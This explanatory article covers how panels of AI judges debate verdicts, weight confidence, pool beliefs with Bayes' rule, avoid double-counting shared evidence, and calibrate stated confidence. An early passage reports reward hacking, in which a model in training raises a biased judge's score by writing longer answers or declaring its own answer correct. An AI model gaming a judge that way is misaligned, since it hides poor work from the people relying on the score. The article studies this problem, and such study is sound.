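# Confidence-weighted debate between AI judges: how it reaches agreement and when the agreement is wrong

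## How several AI judges debate a verdict

An AI judge is a large language model asked to judge a case, such as which of two answers is better, whether a claim is true, or whether a piece of code works. In confidence-weighted debate, a panel of judges considers the same case, and each judge first gives a verdict alone. Each then reads the others' verdicts and reasons, along with an estimated probability that each verdict is right, and gives a new verdict. This repeats until the judges agree or reach a set number of rounds.

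People use AI judges because human judgment is too slow and expensive for the volume of text that language models produce. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists their main uses as including comparing models, selecting synthetic training data and providing the reward signal in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a score for each attempt and shifts toward whatever scores well. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also mentions grading student essays, checking claims against sources, flagging unsafe content and assessing other models' reasoning.

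A biased judge probably does the most harm in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge's score is the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term and random noise. A model in training can raise that score by doing better work or by exploiting the bias, such as by writing longer answers or declaring its own answer correct, and you can't tell from the score alone which it did. The choice of judge matters even without such exploitation. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five different judges, and its final scores varied substantially.

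### Why one judge is often not enough

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the label 96% of the time and Qwen 3 8B 65%. A good score on one benchmark did not reliably predict a good score on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

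Running a judge twice does not reveal position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, with test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, but both had this bias. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Qwen and Gemini deviated from that rate by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

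Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured position bias in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* by swapping the two answers and counting changed verdicts. On LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the smallest judge changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on another of their datasets, changed 14.7%. Position bias fell steadily as accuracy rose, so the stronger models released since then probably change fewer verdicts, but every judge in that comparison changed some.

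The cheapest remedy is to ask more judges and count. A majority vote takes the most common verdict among independent first answers; Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, treat it as a debate with zero rounds. Suppose that seven judges each get 60% of two-way cases right and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least four of them are:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{7-k} = 0.290+0.261+0.131+0.028 \approx 0.71$$

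If seven independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 71% of the time. Majority voting lowers accuracy when the judges are worse than chance, so seven independent judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 29% of the time.

That calculation depends on the judges making independent errors, which copies of one model do not. Yang and colleagues sampled single models repeatedly on LLMBar and estimated the correlation between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Going from one Qwen3-1.7B vote to five raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models were also less accurate than independence would predict.

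Their corrected formula assumes that all the judges have the same chance of being right on a given case, and that this chance varies more from case to case when the correlation is higher. It predicted the accuracy of the same-model panels to within two percentage points. With a correlation of 0.7, it predicts 60.4% accuracy for the panel of seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, compared with 71% for the independent panel. Adding votes from the same model therefore improves accuracy very little. The argument for debate is that judges who read one another's reasons may correct errors that counting votes cannot.

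### A reference protocol

Hu and colleagues describe a simple version of debate that is a useful reference. Seven copies of one model act as judges and follow this procedure.

1. In round 0, each copy receives the case separately and writes a few steps of reasoning and a verdict. The sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the text, is 1.0, high enough for copies of one model to differ.
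2. In each later round, every copy receives the case again together with the evaluations from the round before, and writes a fresh evaluation. All seven work in parallel, so no judge speaks first.
3. After each of these later rounds, the program checks whether all seven verdicts match. If they do, the debate ends with that verdict.
4. If ten rounds pass without unanimity, the majority of the last seven verdicts decides.

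The check for unanimity comes only after a revision, at least in the published pseudocode, so seven judges who agree from the start still go through one round of debate. One case therefore takes 14 to 77 model calls, compared with seven for a majority vote, though Hu and colleagues also propose a statistical stopping test that usually ends the debate sooner. They recommend seven judges after trying panels of 3 to 11 copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The evidence for that number is weak, because the differences between panel sizes were smaller than the reported error on every benchmark.

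The prompts are short. In Hu and colleagues' example, a user asks what a bomb is and tells the assistant to avoid safety issues. The first candidate answer is one neutral sentence. The second is longer, names explosive materials and mentions terrorism. The opening prompt tells the judge to pick the answer that better follows the user's instructions, to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, and to finish with a 1 or a 2.

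The follow-up prompt gives the other judges' evaluations and reasoning, then repeats the task almost word for word. It adds one instruction: "Consider the previous judges evaluations, but make your own assessment." The two halves of that instruction are in tension, and how far a judge changes its evaluation depends on which half the model weighs more heavily.

The prompt describes the earlier evaluations as the work of "other judges", but the pseudocode gives each judge every evaluation from the last round, including its own, and the prompt doesn't mark which one that is. If the program follows the pseudocode, all seven copies read the same text in every round after the first verdicts, and their outputs differ only because of random sampling. A changed verdict is then a new sample from the same model, given more text. The judges also share their verdicts and reasons but not their confidence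 numbers, so a judge that barely preferred the first answer looks the same to the others as one that found the case obvious, unless the wording of its reasons shows the difference.

### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the reference label in the bomb example favors the short answer. In round 0, four judges choose it and three choose the long one, so a majority vote would be correct. In round 1, one of the four is persuaded by the others' argument that the long answer is more informative and switches, giving the long answer a majority of four to three. In round 2, the remaining three follow the new majority, and the debate ends with all seven judges agreeing on the wrong verdict.

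A debate can also end with the right verdict. If three of seven judges start out right and the other four come to agree with them, the panel ends unanimous and correct. Agreement rises by the same amount as when three wrong judges persuade four right ones, so the vote counts alone can't distinguish the two cases. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, and agreement among the judges doesn't measure it directly.

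Hu and colleagues plotted how many of seven AI judges were right on each JudgeBench case, round by round. At round 0 the counts were spread out. By round 2, the judges were either all right or all wrong on most cases. Hu and colleagues also prove, under assumptions that include independent responses, that debate beats a majority vote. In their experiments it usually did, but it also made some errors unanimous.

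Copies of one model can all reach the same wrong verdict without debating. With a correlation of 0.7, the formula that Yang and colleagues use predicts that seven judges, each right 60% of the time, will all be right on 42% of cases and all wrong on 23% before any of them reads another's verdict. A consensus can still be good evidence that a verdict is right, but how good depends on the share of unanimous panels that are wrong, which the panel itself cannot measure.

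### Where the method came from

The name "debate" also refers to an older method, two-sided debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a separate judge, originally a human, decides which was more truthful and useful. The debaters do not vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the method raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of weaker models.

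Debate in which models revise their own answers goes back to Du, Li and colleagues' *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They wanted better answers to problems rather than better verdicts on other people's answers, and mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. On grade-school math, one copy got 77% right, a majority vote 81% and debate 85%. The copies almost always settled on one answer, although nothing guarantees that they will. In some cases, every copy began with a wrong answer and the group finished with the right one.

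Du and colleagues also found that asking for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" led to shorter debates than offering those opinions as "additional advice". Prompts that made the models more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. The researchers described the models as "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so.

A few months later, *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied debate to judging text. By default, two copies of a model, each with its own persona, took turns over two rounds without being asked to reach a consensus. A majority vote or an average score then decided the verdict. On 80 open-ended questions, agreement with human annotators rose from 53.8% for a single ChatGPT judge to 60.0% for the debating pair, a gain of five questions. With GPT-4 it rose from 61.3% to 63.8%, a gain of two. When both copies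 had the same persona, debate no longer improved meaningfully on a single judge. This result is in slight tension with later protocols that use identical copies.

### Adding confidence

Confidence entered the discussion with Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*. Their panel had three different models, ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2, on the reasoning that copies of one model share its blind spots. Each gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. For the next round, a prompt grouped the answers and set out the explanations and the confidence behind each. The discussion ended at consensus or after three rounds, and a weighted vote then chose the answer $a$ with the largest total

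$$\sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence of judge $i$, $a_i$ is its answer, and $f$ is a function that corrects the stated confidence. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for judges who gave answer $a$ and 0 for the rest.

Weighting votes by confidence can overturn a majority. Suppose four judges prefer the first answer with confidence 0.55, three prefer the second with confidence 0.90, and the votes are weighted by these uncorrected numbers. The first answer's total is 2.2 and the second's is 2.7, so the minority wins. Whether it should win depends on whether judges who report 0.90 confidence are right about 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that a plain majority vote after the discussion worked nearly as well as a weighted one.

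Confidence scores may matter more during the debate than at the final count. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) paired two different models and examined cases where only one began with the right answer. Without confidence scores, fewer than half of those pairs ended up agreeing on it. Lin and Hooi then had each model attach a score from 0 to 100 to its reasons and answer, adjusted the scores with a correction fitted beforehand, and showed the result to the other model. After two rounds, the more confident model's answer became the final one. The rest of the procedure was close to Du and colleagues', and the same confidence field could be added to Hu and colleagues' follow-up prompt without any other change.

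Some methods use confidence to decide whether a case needs a debate, according to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026). Liu and colleagues use confidence without any debate. They give more confident judges more weight in a training reward and discard attempts on which the judges disagree strongly. This combined method beat every individual judge, whereas a plain average of the judges' scores had failed to beat the best one. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the weighting and how much from the discarding.

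*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) identifies two problems with having models state their confidence in a verdict. Models often state high confidence in wrong answers, and even when the stated confidence is accurate, the models reading it may ignore it or adjust too much or too little. The paper's remedy is to train the models for each skill separately, first to state a confidence that matches how often they are right, and then to properly use the confidence that others state.

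## The Bayesian rule for combining judges' beliefs

Bayes' rule gives a proper way to combine judges' confidence when their evidence is independent. Suppose a panel of three compares two responses. Judge A is 90% sure that response 1 is better. Judges B and C are each 60% sure that response 2 is better, so each gives response 1 a 40% chance. A majority vote picks response 2. Averaging the three probabilities narrowly picks response 1, with a 57% chance. Bayes' rule gives response 1 an 80% chance.

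### Deriving the rule

The calculation uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 90% corresponds to odds of 9, and 40% to odds of 2/3. Before any judge looks at the case, the claim that response 1 is better has prior odds $O_0$, which equal 1 if nothing favors either response.

Each judge $i$ then finds some evidence $e_i$ in the case. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly that evidence favors response 1:

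$$L_i = \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{response 1 is better})}{P(e_i \mid \text{response 2 is better})}$$

By Bayes' rule, a judge who has only this evidence should hold odds of $O_0 L_i$. The judges' ratios can be multiplied if their evidence is conditionally independent. This means that among cases where response 1 is better, knowing what one judge found doesn't help predict what another found, and the same is true among cases where response 2 is better. The panel's odds are then $O = O_0 L_1 L_2 \cdots L_n$.

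Judges report probabilities rather than likelihood ratios, but a judge who reports $p_i$ has odds $p_i/(1-p_i) = O_0 L_i$, so dividing those odds by the prior odds recovers the ratio. On the logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition:

$$\log O = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; (n-1)\log O_0$$

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, call this corrected Bayesian pooling. Every judge's report includes the prior, so the sum contains it $n$ times, and the last term removes the extra copies. If the prior odds are even, that term is zero and the rule just adds the judges' log-odds.

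In the example, judge A contributes ln 9 = 2.20, and B and C contribute ln(2/3) = −0.41 each. The total is 1.39, or ln 4, which means odds of 4 to 1 and a probability of 80%. Judge A outweighs B and C because 90% is more than five times as far from even odds as 60% on the log-odds scale. It would take six opposing judges at 60% to outweigh A.

The same three reports give weaker support for response 1 if the judges share a prior that favors it. Suppose they all know that response 1 comes from a model that wins 60% of such comparisons, and each has already included this in its report. The prior odds are 1.5, so the panel's odds are 4/1.5² = 1.78, or 64%.

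### Averaging and multiplying

*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes averaging the probabilities as a common way to combine AI judges, but argues that an average cannot account for differences in the judges' reliability. An average also can't be more extreme than the most confident judge. If two judges with independent evidence are each 70% sure of the same response, their average is 70%, while Bayes' rule gives 84%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that the arithmetic mean is under-confident and distorts the forecasters' information.

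Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging can be justified "procedurally" but not "epistemically", meaning that it may be a fair way to give everyone a say but is not how a rational person would use the evidence. They defend multiplication for people with private information. For people who share information, they defend geometric pooling, which for two options means averaging the log-odds instead of adding them. In the three-judge example, geometric pooling gives response 1 a 61% chance.

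Multiplying odds depends much more on the judges' confidence being accurate than averaging does. Suppose A is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90%. The correct odds are then 1.5 × (2/3)² = 2/3, so the probability for response 1 falls from 80% to 40% and the panel should choose response 2. The average falls only from 57% to 47%.

Errors of this size do occur. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's confidence with outcomes on 490 pairs of answers. When the model assigned a probability above 80% to the text of a verdict for the first answer, that probability averaged 98%, but the first answer won only 61% of the time. Adding log-odds would treat such a verdict as odds of 49 to 1, when the win rate supports only about 1.6 to 1. Asking the model to state a probability worked better. In the top group, the stated probability averaged 88%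 and the first answer won 76% of the time.

The rule can also use plain verdicts if each judge's accuracy is known. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) analyzes this version, in which a judge that is right with probability $p$ gets a vote with weight $\log(p/(1-p))$. A judge that is right half the time gets zero weight. A judge that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight, and its reversed vote counts as much as the vote of a judge that is right 70% of the time.

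Li tried this on JudgeBench with 38 judges, estimating each judge's accuracy from half the cases and testing on the rest. The weighted vote was right on 73.9% of cases and the plain majority on 70.4%. But the weighted vote gave much worse probabilities than using the share of judges who voted each way. Its log loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes, was 1.231, compared with 0.568 for the vote share. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.693.

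The likely reason is that the 38 judges came from nine model families and so were not independent. Li proves that adding a judge can never make the panel worse if the judges' errors are independent and their accuracies are known. In practice, almost the same weighting applied to only the three most accurate judges was right on 80.3% of cases, with a log loss of 0.501.

### Counting the same evidence twice

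Suppose again that A's 90% is accurate. In the first round of debate, each judge reads the other two reports, applies the rule and arrives at 80%. In the second round, each judge sees three reports of 80%. A judge who treats them as new, independent evidence multiplies the odds to get 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 and reports 98.5%. A third round done the same way would bring the panel to 99.9996%, although no judge has learned anything since the first round.

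The corrected rule avoids this. After the first round, the judges share everything they know, so the shared odds are 4 instead of 1. The rule divides out the two surplus copies, which gives 4³/4² = 4, or 80%, however many rounds follow. Averaging also stays at 80% because it treats the reports as if they all described the same evidence, which is true after the first round.

Engineers have dealt with this problem in sensor networks, where a sensor's own estimate can come back to it inside another sensor's report. They call it "data incest" when sensors reuse one another's reports, according to *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026).

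Agents can also have evidence in common before anyone speaks. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, three AI agents estimate whether a machine is faulty. Each reads a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection. In half the cases the inspection is right 75% of the time, and in the other half it is no better than a coin flip. Suppose an inspection of the more accurate kind indicates a fault and all three sensors indicate none. Each agent should report odds of 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, or a 56% chance of a fault. Averaging these reports gives 56%, and adding their log-odds gives 68%. The corrected rule counts the inspection only once and gives 19%, so the evidence as a whole clearly favors no fault even though each agent thinks a fault is more likely.

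Over all possible readings, with reports from two Qwen3.5 models, the log loss was 0.440 for the corrected rule, 0.514 for averaging and 0.560 for adding log-odds without the correction. So when judges share evidence, the uncorrected Bayesian rule can do worse than averaging, which it was meant to improve on.

In an ordinary panel of AI judges, nearly all the evidence is shared. The judges read the same case and the same instructions, and they often learned from much of the same training data. If a code comment wrongly states that a function handles empty lists, three judges who believe it are all repeating one piece of evidence. Each judge's only private evidence is its own reading of the case, such as which details it picked up. If the judges are copies of one model, their readings differ only through random variation in sampling.

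*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) discusses a jury model by Dietrich and List in which all jurors base their votes on the same evidence. In that model, adding jurors does not guarantee a correct verdict, because the evidence can mislead even perfectly competent jurors. In Bara's own experiment, language models extracted estimates from synthetic documents, and a formula that assumed the estimates were independent combined them into a range for the true value. When every estimate came from the same document, the range contained the true value 94% of the time with one estimate but only 26% of the time with 32.

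If the correlation between judges' errors is known, there is a standard discount. When errors are normally distributed with a common variance and correlation $\rho$, then $k$ judges are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.7, which is roughly what Yang, Hou and Yang estimated for copies of MiniMax judges, seven judges are worth 1.35 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.43.

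For yes-or-no reports, the exact discount differs slightly. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated it and tested whether language models apply it. Their prompts described two sources that each issue three reports about a hidden fact, with each report right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3, 1.70, 1.27 or 1 independent reports, depending on how strongly the source's reports are correlated.

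Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly all of 2,976 cases when told the degree of dependence as a number. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior.

Instructing the models to count each source once helped only in some conditions. It nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were fully dependent, but tripled it when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction, which made their answers worse whenever the reports were less than fully dependent.

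The strong models' success probably won't fully carry over to debate, because judges aren't told how much their colleagues' errors overlap. When Shao and colleagues replaced the numbers with a verbal description of the dependence, Opus matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. With the numbers, both had matched it in all 998. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since the exact probability depends on the withheld numbers.

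Weaker judges can treat repetition as confirmation. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Phi4, another small model, went from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that the reprints came from one source did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note.

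When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted no claims, so separate names seem to have influenced it more than repetition did. These models are small or old, and current ones probably do better. But Hu and colleagues' debate prompt gives the same kind of cue by presenting each copy's evaluation as the work of a separate judge.

A judge also can't solve the problem by comparing the reports, because Bara proves that the reports alone can't generally show whether they are independent. Two judges may write nearly the same reason because they found the same real flaw separately, or because one repeated the other. Bara tested a filter that groups similar reports to estimate the number of sources. Changing how the reports were presented shifted its estimate by 1.4 sources on average, while quadrupling the true number of sources shifted it by 0.04. A debate program can detect copying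 more easily than the judges can, since it can track which text it gave to each judge.

### What judges with private evidence must tell each other

Judges can have different evidence, such as when one runs the code and another checks its documentation. *PACE* (2026) argues that talking can add information only when the evidence is split in this way. Chu and Shen asked what the agents then need to tell each other.

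Judges' probabilities can leave out information needed to answer the question. In Chu and Shen's example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, another knows which type the customer received, and both types are equally likely. Asked whether the order is correct, each agent rightly answers 50%, whichever type it saw. Any rule that combines the two probabilities also gives 50%, even though comparing the two connector types would settle the question. The Bayesian rule fails here because the agents' evidence is not conditionally independent. If the order is correct, knowing the type ordered tells you the type delivered.

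Chu and Shen tested a harder version on 60 cases, with capacity and temperature requirements as well as connector types. The corrected rule for combining probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases. When a model received the specifications themselves and made the final decision, it was right in all 60. The two Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so better calibration would not have helped them.

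Which facts to send may depend on what the other agent needs. In another task, one agent held a manual of error codes and a second knew which code had come up. Messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the first agent sent as many rows of the manual as would fit, 74 of 100 answers were correct. When the second agent named its code first, all 100 were. For manuals of up to 64 rows, naming the code first no longer helped when the rows were written in a more compact format, because the whole manual then fit into a single message.

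Even with complete information, the models did not always answer correctly. Given a full 1,024-row manual in compact code, Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and it answered all 25 only when allowed to reason for longer. The smaller Gemma model often failed during the exchange, leaving out the code in 32 of 50 conversations. These results come from synthetic tasks and fairly small open models.

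Larger groups of agents don't reliably share what they know either. In *PACE*'s experiments, the agents disclosed all the private criteria the group needed in only 6% of cases. Chu and Shen also cite HiddenBench, a benchmark that splits the relevant facts among several agents. Groups there reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with every fact.

The message "the code fails on an empty list" is more useful to a panel of judges than "30%". Debate protocols that pass on reasons allow such messages, but the judge still has to mention the fact, and adding a confidence score doesn't make up for leaving it out.

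### The Belief Engine

None of the protocols described so far makes a judge follow the Bayesian rule, and the weight a judge gives each colleague's report is unknown. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) computes the update outside the language model. The system was built to simulate people changing their minds in political debates, but it has the most explicit log-odds update available for debating language models.

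After each message, a language model extracts the arguments and labels each one as for or against the proposition under debate. A scorer rates each argument's strength from 0 to 1. To avoid counting an argument twice, the program compares it with earlier ones on the same side and, if two are nearly the same, keeps only the stronger. It then computes the debater's stance $S$, which runs from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully for), and instructs the debater to write its next message from that position. The formula is

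$$L = \sum_{i} p_i \ln(1 + s_i \gamma_i), \qquad S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-L}} - 1$$

where the sum runs over the arguments that the program has kept, $p_i$ is +1 for an argument in favor and −1 for one against, and $s_i$ is its strength. The weight $\gamma_i$ depends on where the argument came from. For the arguments that a debater starts with it equals the anchoring parameter $a$, and for those that come up later it equals the uptake parameter $u$.

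With an uptake of 0.5, a new argument of strength 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.4 if it is in favor and divides them by 1.4 if it is against. An argument in favor would move a debater at even odds to 58%, a stance of about +0.17, compared with +0.6 for the 80% in the three-judge example. The factor $1 + s_i\gamma_i$ takes the place of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, but it depends on how strong the argument is judged to be. Either a language model or a classifier trained on people's ratings of argument quality assigns the strengths, so a well-made argument for a false claim moves the stance toward that claim.

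The uptake and anchoring parameters worked as intended. Debaters began strongly in favor of compulsory voting, at about +0.93, and faced 15 rounds of counterarguments. With GPT-4o-mini as the debater, raising uptake from 0.2 to 1 moved the final stance from +0.81 to −0.49. Raising anchoring from 0.2 to 1 moved the final stance from −0.37 to +0.80. Qwen and Gemma models showed the same pattern.

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues also ran 150 debates between two agents that started on opposite sides, at +0.75 and −0.75. After 15 rounds, a separate model scored the agents' final positions. The average gap between them was 0.53 with the Belief Engine, 1.12 when a prompt asked the agents to reconsider after each message, and 1.02 when the agents could also look up earlier arguments. The debates covered only five topics, and a test that treated each topic as one observation gave p = 0.06. Anchoring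 did not affect this comparison, because the program took each starting stance as a fixed number.

The filter for repeated arguments passed a simple check in which repeating the same claim three or five times left the stance unchanged. But on natural conversations, turning the filter off made the predictions slightly better. The filter also relies on similarity, so Bara's objection applies to it. It would count a flaw only once even if two judges found it independently, and it could count the same mistake twice if the wording differed.

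The researchers also used the formula to predict how 2,495 people's opinions changed in online discussions. Its typical error was 0.466 on the stance scale, slightly lower than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed their mind. More than half of the participants had not changed their minds.

These tests don't show whether the Belief Engine makes verdicts more accurate, because the propositions, such as whether to subsidize journalism, had no reference labels. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues warn that less disagreement does not mean more truth. To adapt the engine for AI judges, someone would have to measure how often each kind of argument turns out to be right on labeled cases and set the argument strengths accordingly.

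## How confidence is measured, calibrated and passed between judges

The Bayesian rule needs a probability from each judge, but a language model's verdict doesn't come with one. A confidence-weighted debate therefore has to get a number from each model, correct it if it is misleading, and pass it to the other judges in a form that affects their next verdicts. Researchers have mostly studied these steps on questions with known answers, such as math problems and multiple-choice exams. Their results may apply only partly to judging other people's text, where mistakes are harder to check.

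### Where the number comes from

The simplest method is to ask each judge to state its confidence. Lin and Hooi use scores from 0 to 100, while *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* uses whole numbers from 0 to 10. When Lin and Hooi rounded the stated scores to the coarser scale, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on one of their four benchmarks and changed by a point or less on the other three.

Another method reads the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lin and Hooi take the $n$ tokens that make up the final answer, multiply their probabilities and take the $n$-th root:

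$$c = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

An answer whose two tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 gets a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.73. Without the root, long answers would score lower than short ones just because they have more tokens.

Token probabilities are less useful as a measure of confidence when the judge gives its reasons before its verdict. A judge that has just written three sentences in favor of the first answer will almost certainly write "1" next, even if those sentences are weak. The probability then measures whether the verdict follows from the reasons, and is little evidence of whether the reasons are good. This may be why the token probabilities in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* were so much higher than the judge's actual success rate.

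The last common method is to sample the same model several times and count its verdicts. If eight of ten samples favor the first answer, the confidence is 80%. This works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable, but it takes several times as much compute. It also measures how stable a verdict is, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time gets 100% confidence.

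When the judges are copies of one model, their round-0 verdicts are already repeated samples from that model. A judge that reads five verdicts for the first answer and two for the second can see that the model's confidence, measured by sampling, is 5/7, so a separate score would add no information. Repeated sampling is more useful in a panel of different models, where each one can report how consistent its own verdicts are.

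### Calibration error and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts in that bin that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$. Take a judge that gives 60 verdicts at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 verdicts at 60%, of which 22 are right. The gaps are 20 points and 5 points, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

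A judge can have no calibration error and still be useless for weighting. If it is right 70% of the time and reports 70% on every case, its confidence is accurate on average, but the other judges can't tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. A second measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Adding log-odds requires both good ranking and good calibration, because ranking determines which judge counts for more and calibration determines by how much.

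Small models do badly on both calibration error and AUROC when they state their confidence as a number. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, stated confidence on a set of hard questions had a calibration error of 0.257 and an AUROC of 0.644 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.217 and 0.576 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples worked much better, with calibration errors of about 0.16 and AUROCs of about 0.85 for both models.

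Larger models are also overconfident. Lin and Hooi tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-4 on four benchmarks, and the calibration error of their stated confidence ranged from 0.14 to 0.69. The error was highest on a benchmark of arithmetic with large numbers. Token probabilities were no more reliable, with errors from 0.09 to 0.53. These models are old, but evidence from debates between newer models shows that the problem persists in at least some settings.

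### Correcting the number afterward

Platt scaling is a standard correction for overconfidence. It takes cases with known answers and fits a curve that converts the raw score $s$ into the probability of being right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

The fitting procedure chooses $A$ and $B$ so that the output matches the outcomes of those cases. With $A = 4$ and $B = -2.4$, a stated confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.77, 0.7 becomes 0.60, and 1.0 becomes only 0.83.

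As long as $A$ is positive, a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. Platt scaling therefore changes the gaps between scores but not the ranking of verdicts from a single model, or from a panel of copies that share one curve. In a panel of different models, each model has its own curve, so the ranking can reverse. Suppose one model is right 65% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and another is right 75% of the time when it reports 80%. The second model's verdict should count for more, but weighting by raw scores would favor the first.

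Lin and Hooi found this effect when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 debated questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When only one model was right and their confidence scores differed, the right model had the higher raw token probability in 61% of cases at round 0 and in 27% after one round of debate. With Platt scaling, the figures were 67% and 57%. Final answers were 80.1% accurate with raw scores and 83.5% accurate with Platt-scaled scores. Raw scores also tied far more often, which left the models no difference in confidence to compare.

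Platt scaling mattered less when the models stated their confidence in words. Across the same four benchmarks and two pairs of models, it raised final accuracy by 2 to 5 points on the arithmetic benchmark and changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points on the other three, sometimes lowering it. So its main benefit seems to come from putting different models on a common scale when their raw confidence numbers are far apart.

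The same experiments included two alternatives. Histogram binning groups scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of answers in its range that were right, but the results were unstable. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores for each token by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme. It works only when token probabilities are available.

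All of these methods need labeled cases of the same kind as those the panel will judge. This is a serious limitation for AI judges, which people use largely because human labels are scarce. Lin and Hooi used 200 to 1,000 questions from each benchmark and did not test whether a curve fitted on one benchmark works on another.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of correcting a model's numbers, researchers can train it to state better ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* does this with reinforcement learning and a logarithmic reward:

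$$r = z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $w$ is the stated confidence. A right answer scores $\log w$ and a wrong one scores $\log(1-w)$. Both scores are negative, so the model does best when its score is as close to zero as possible.

A model maximizes this reward on average by stating its true probability of being right. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $w$, the expected reward is $p\log w + (1-p)\log(1-w)$. Its derivative with respect to $w$ is $p/w - (1-p)/(1-w)$, which is zero only when $w = p$. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% loses 0.67 per answer on average. If it states 90%, it loses 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, for an average loss of 0.98.

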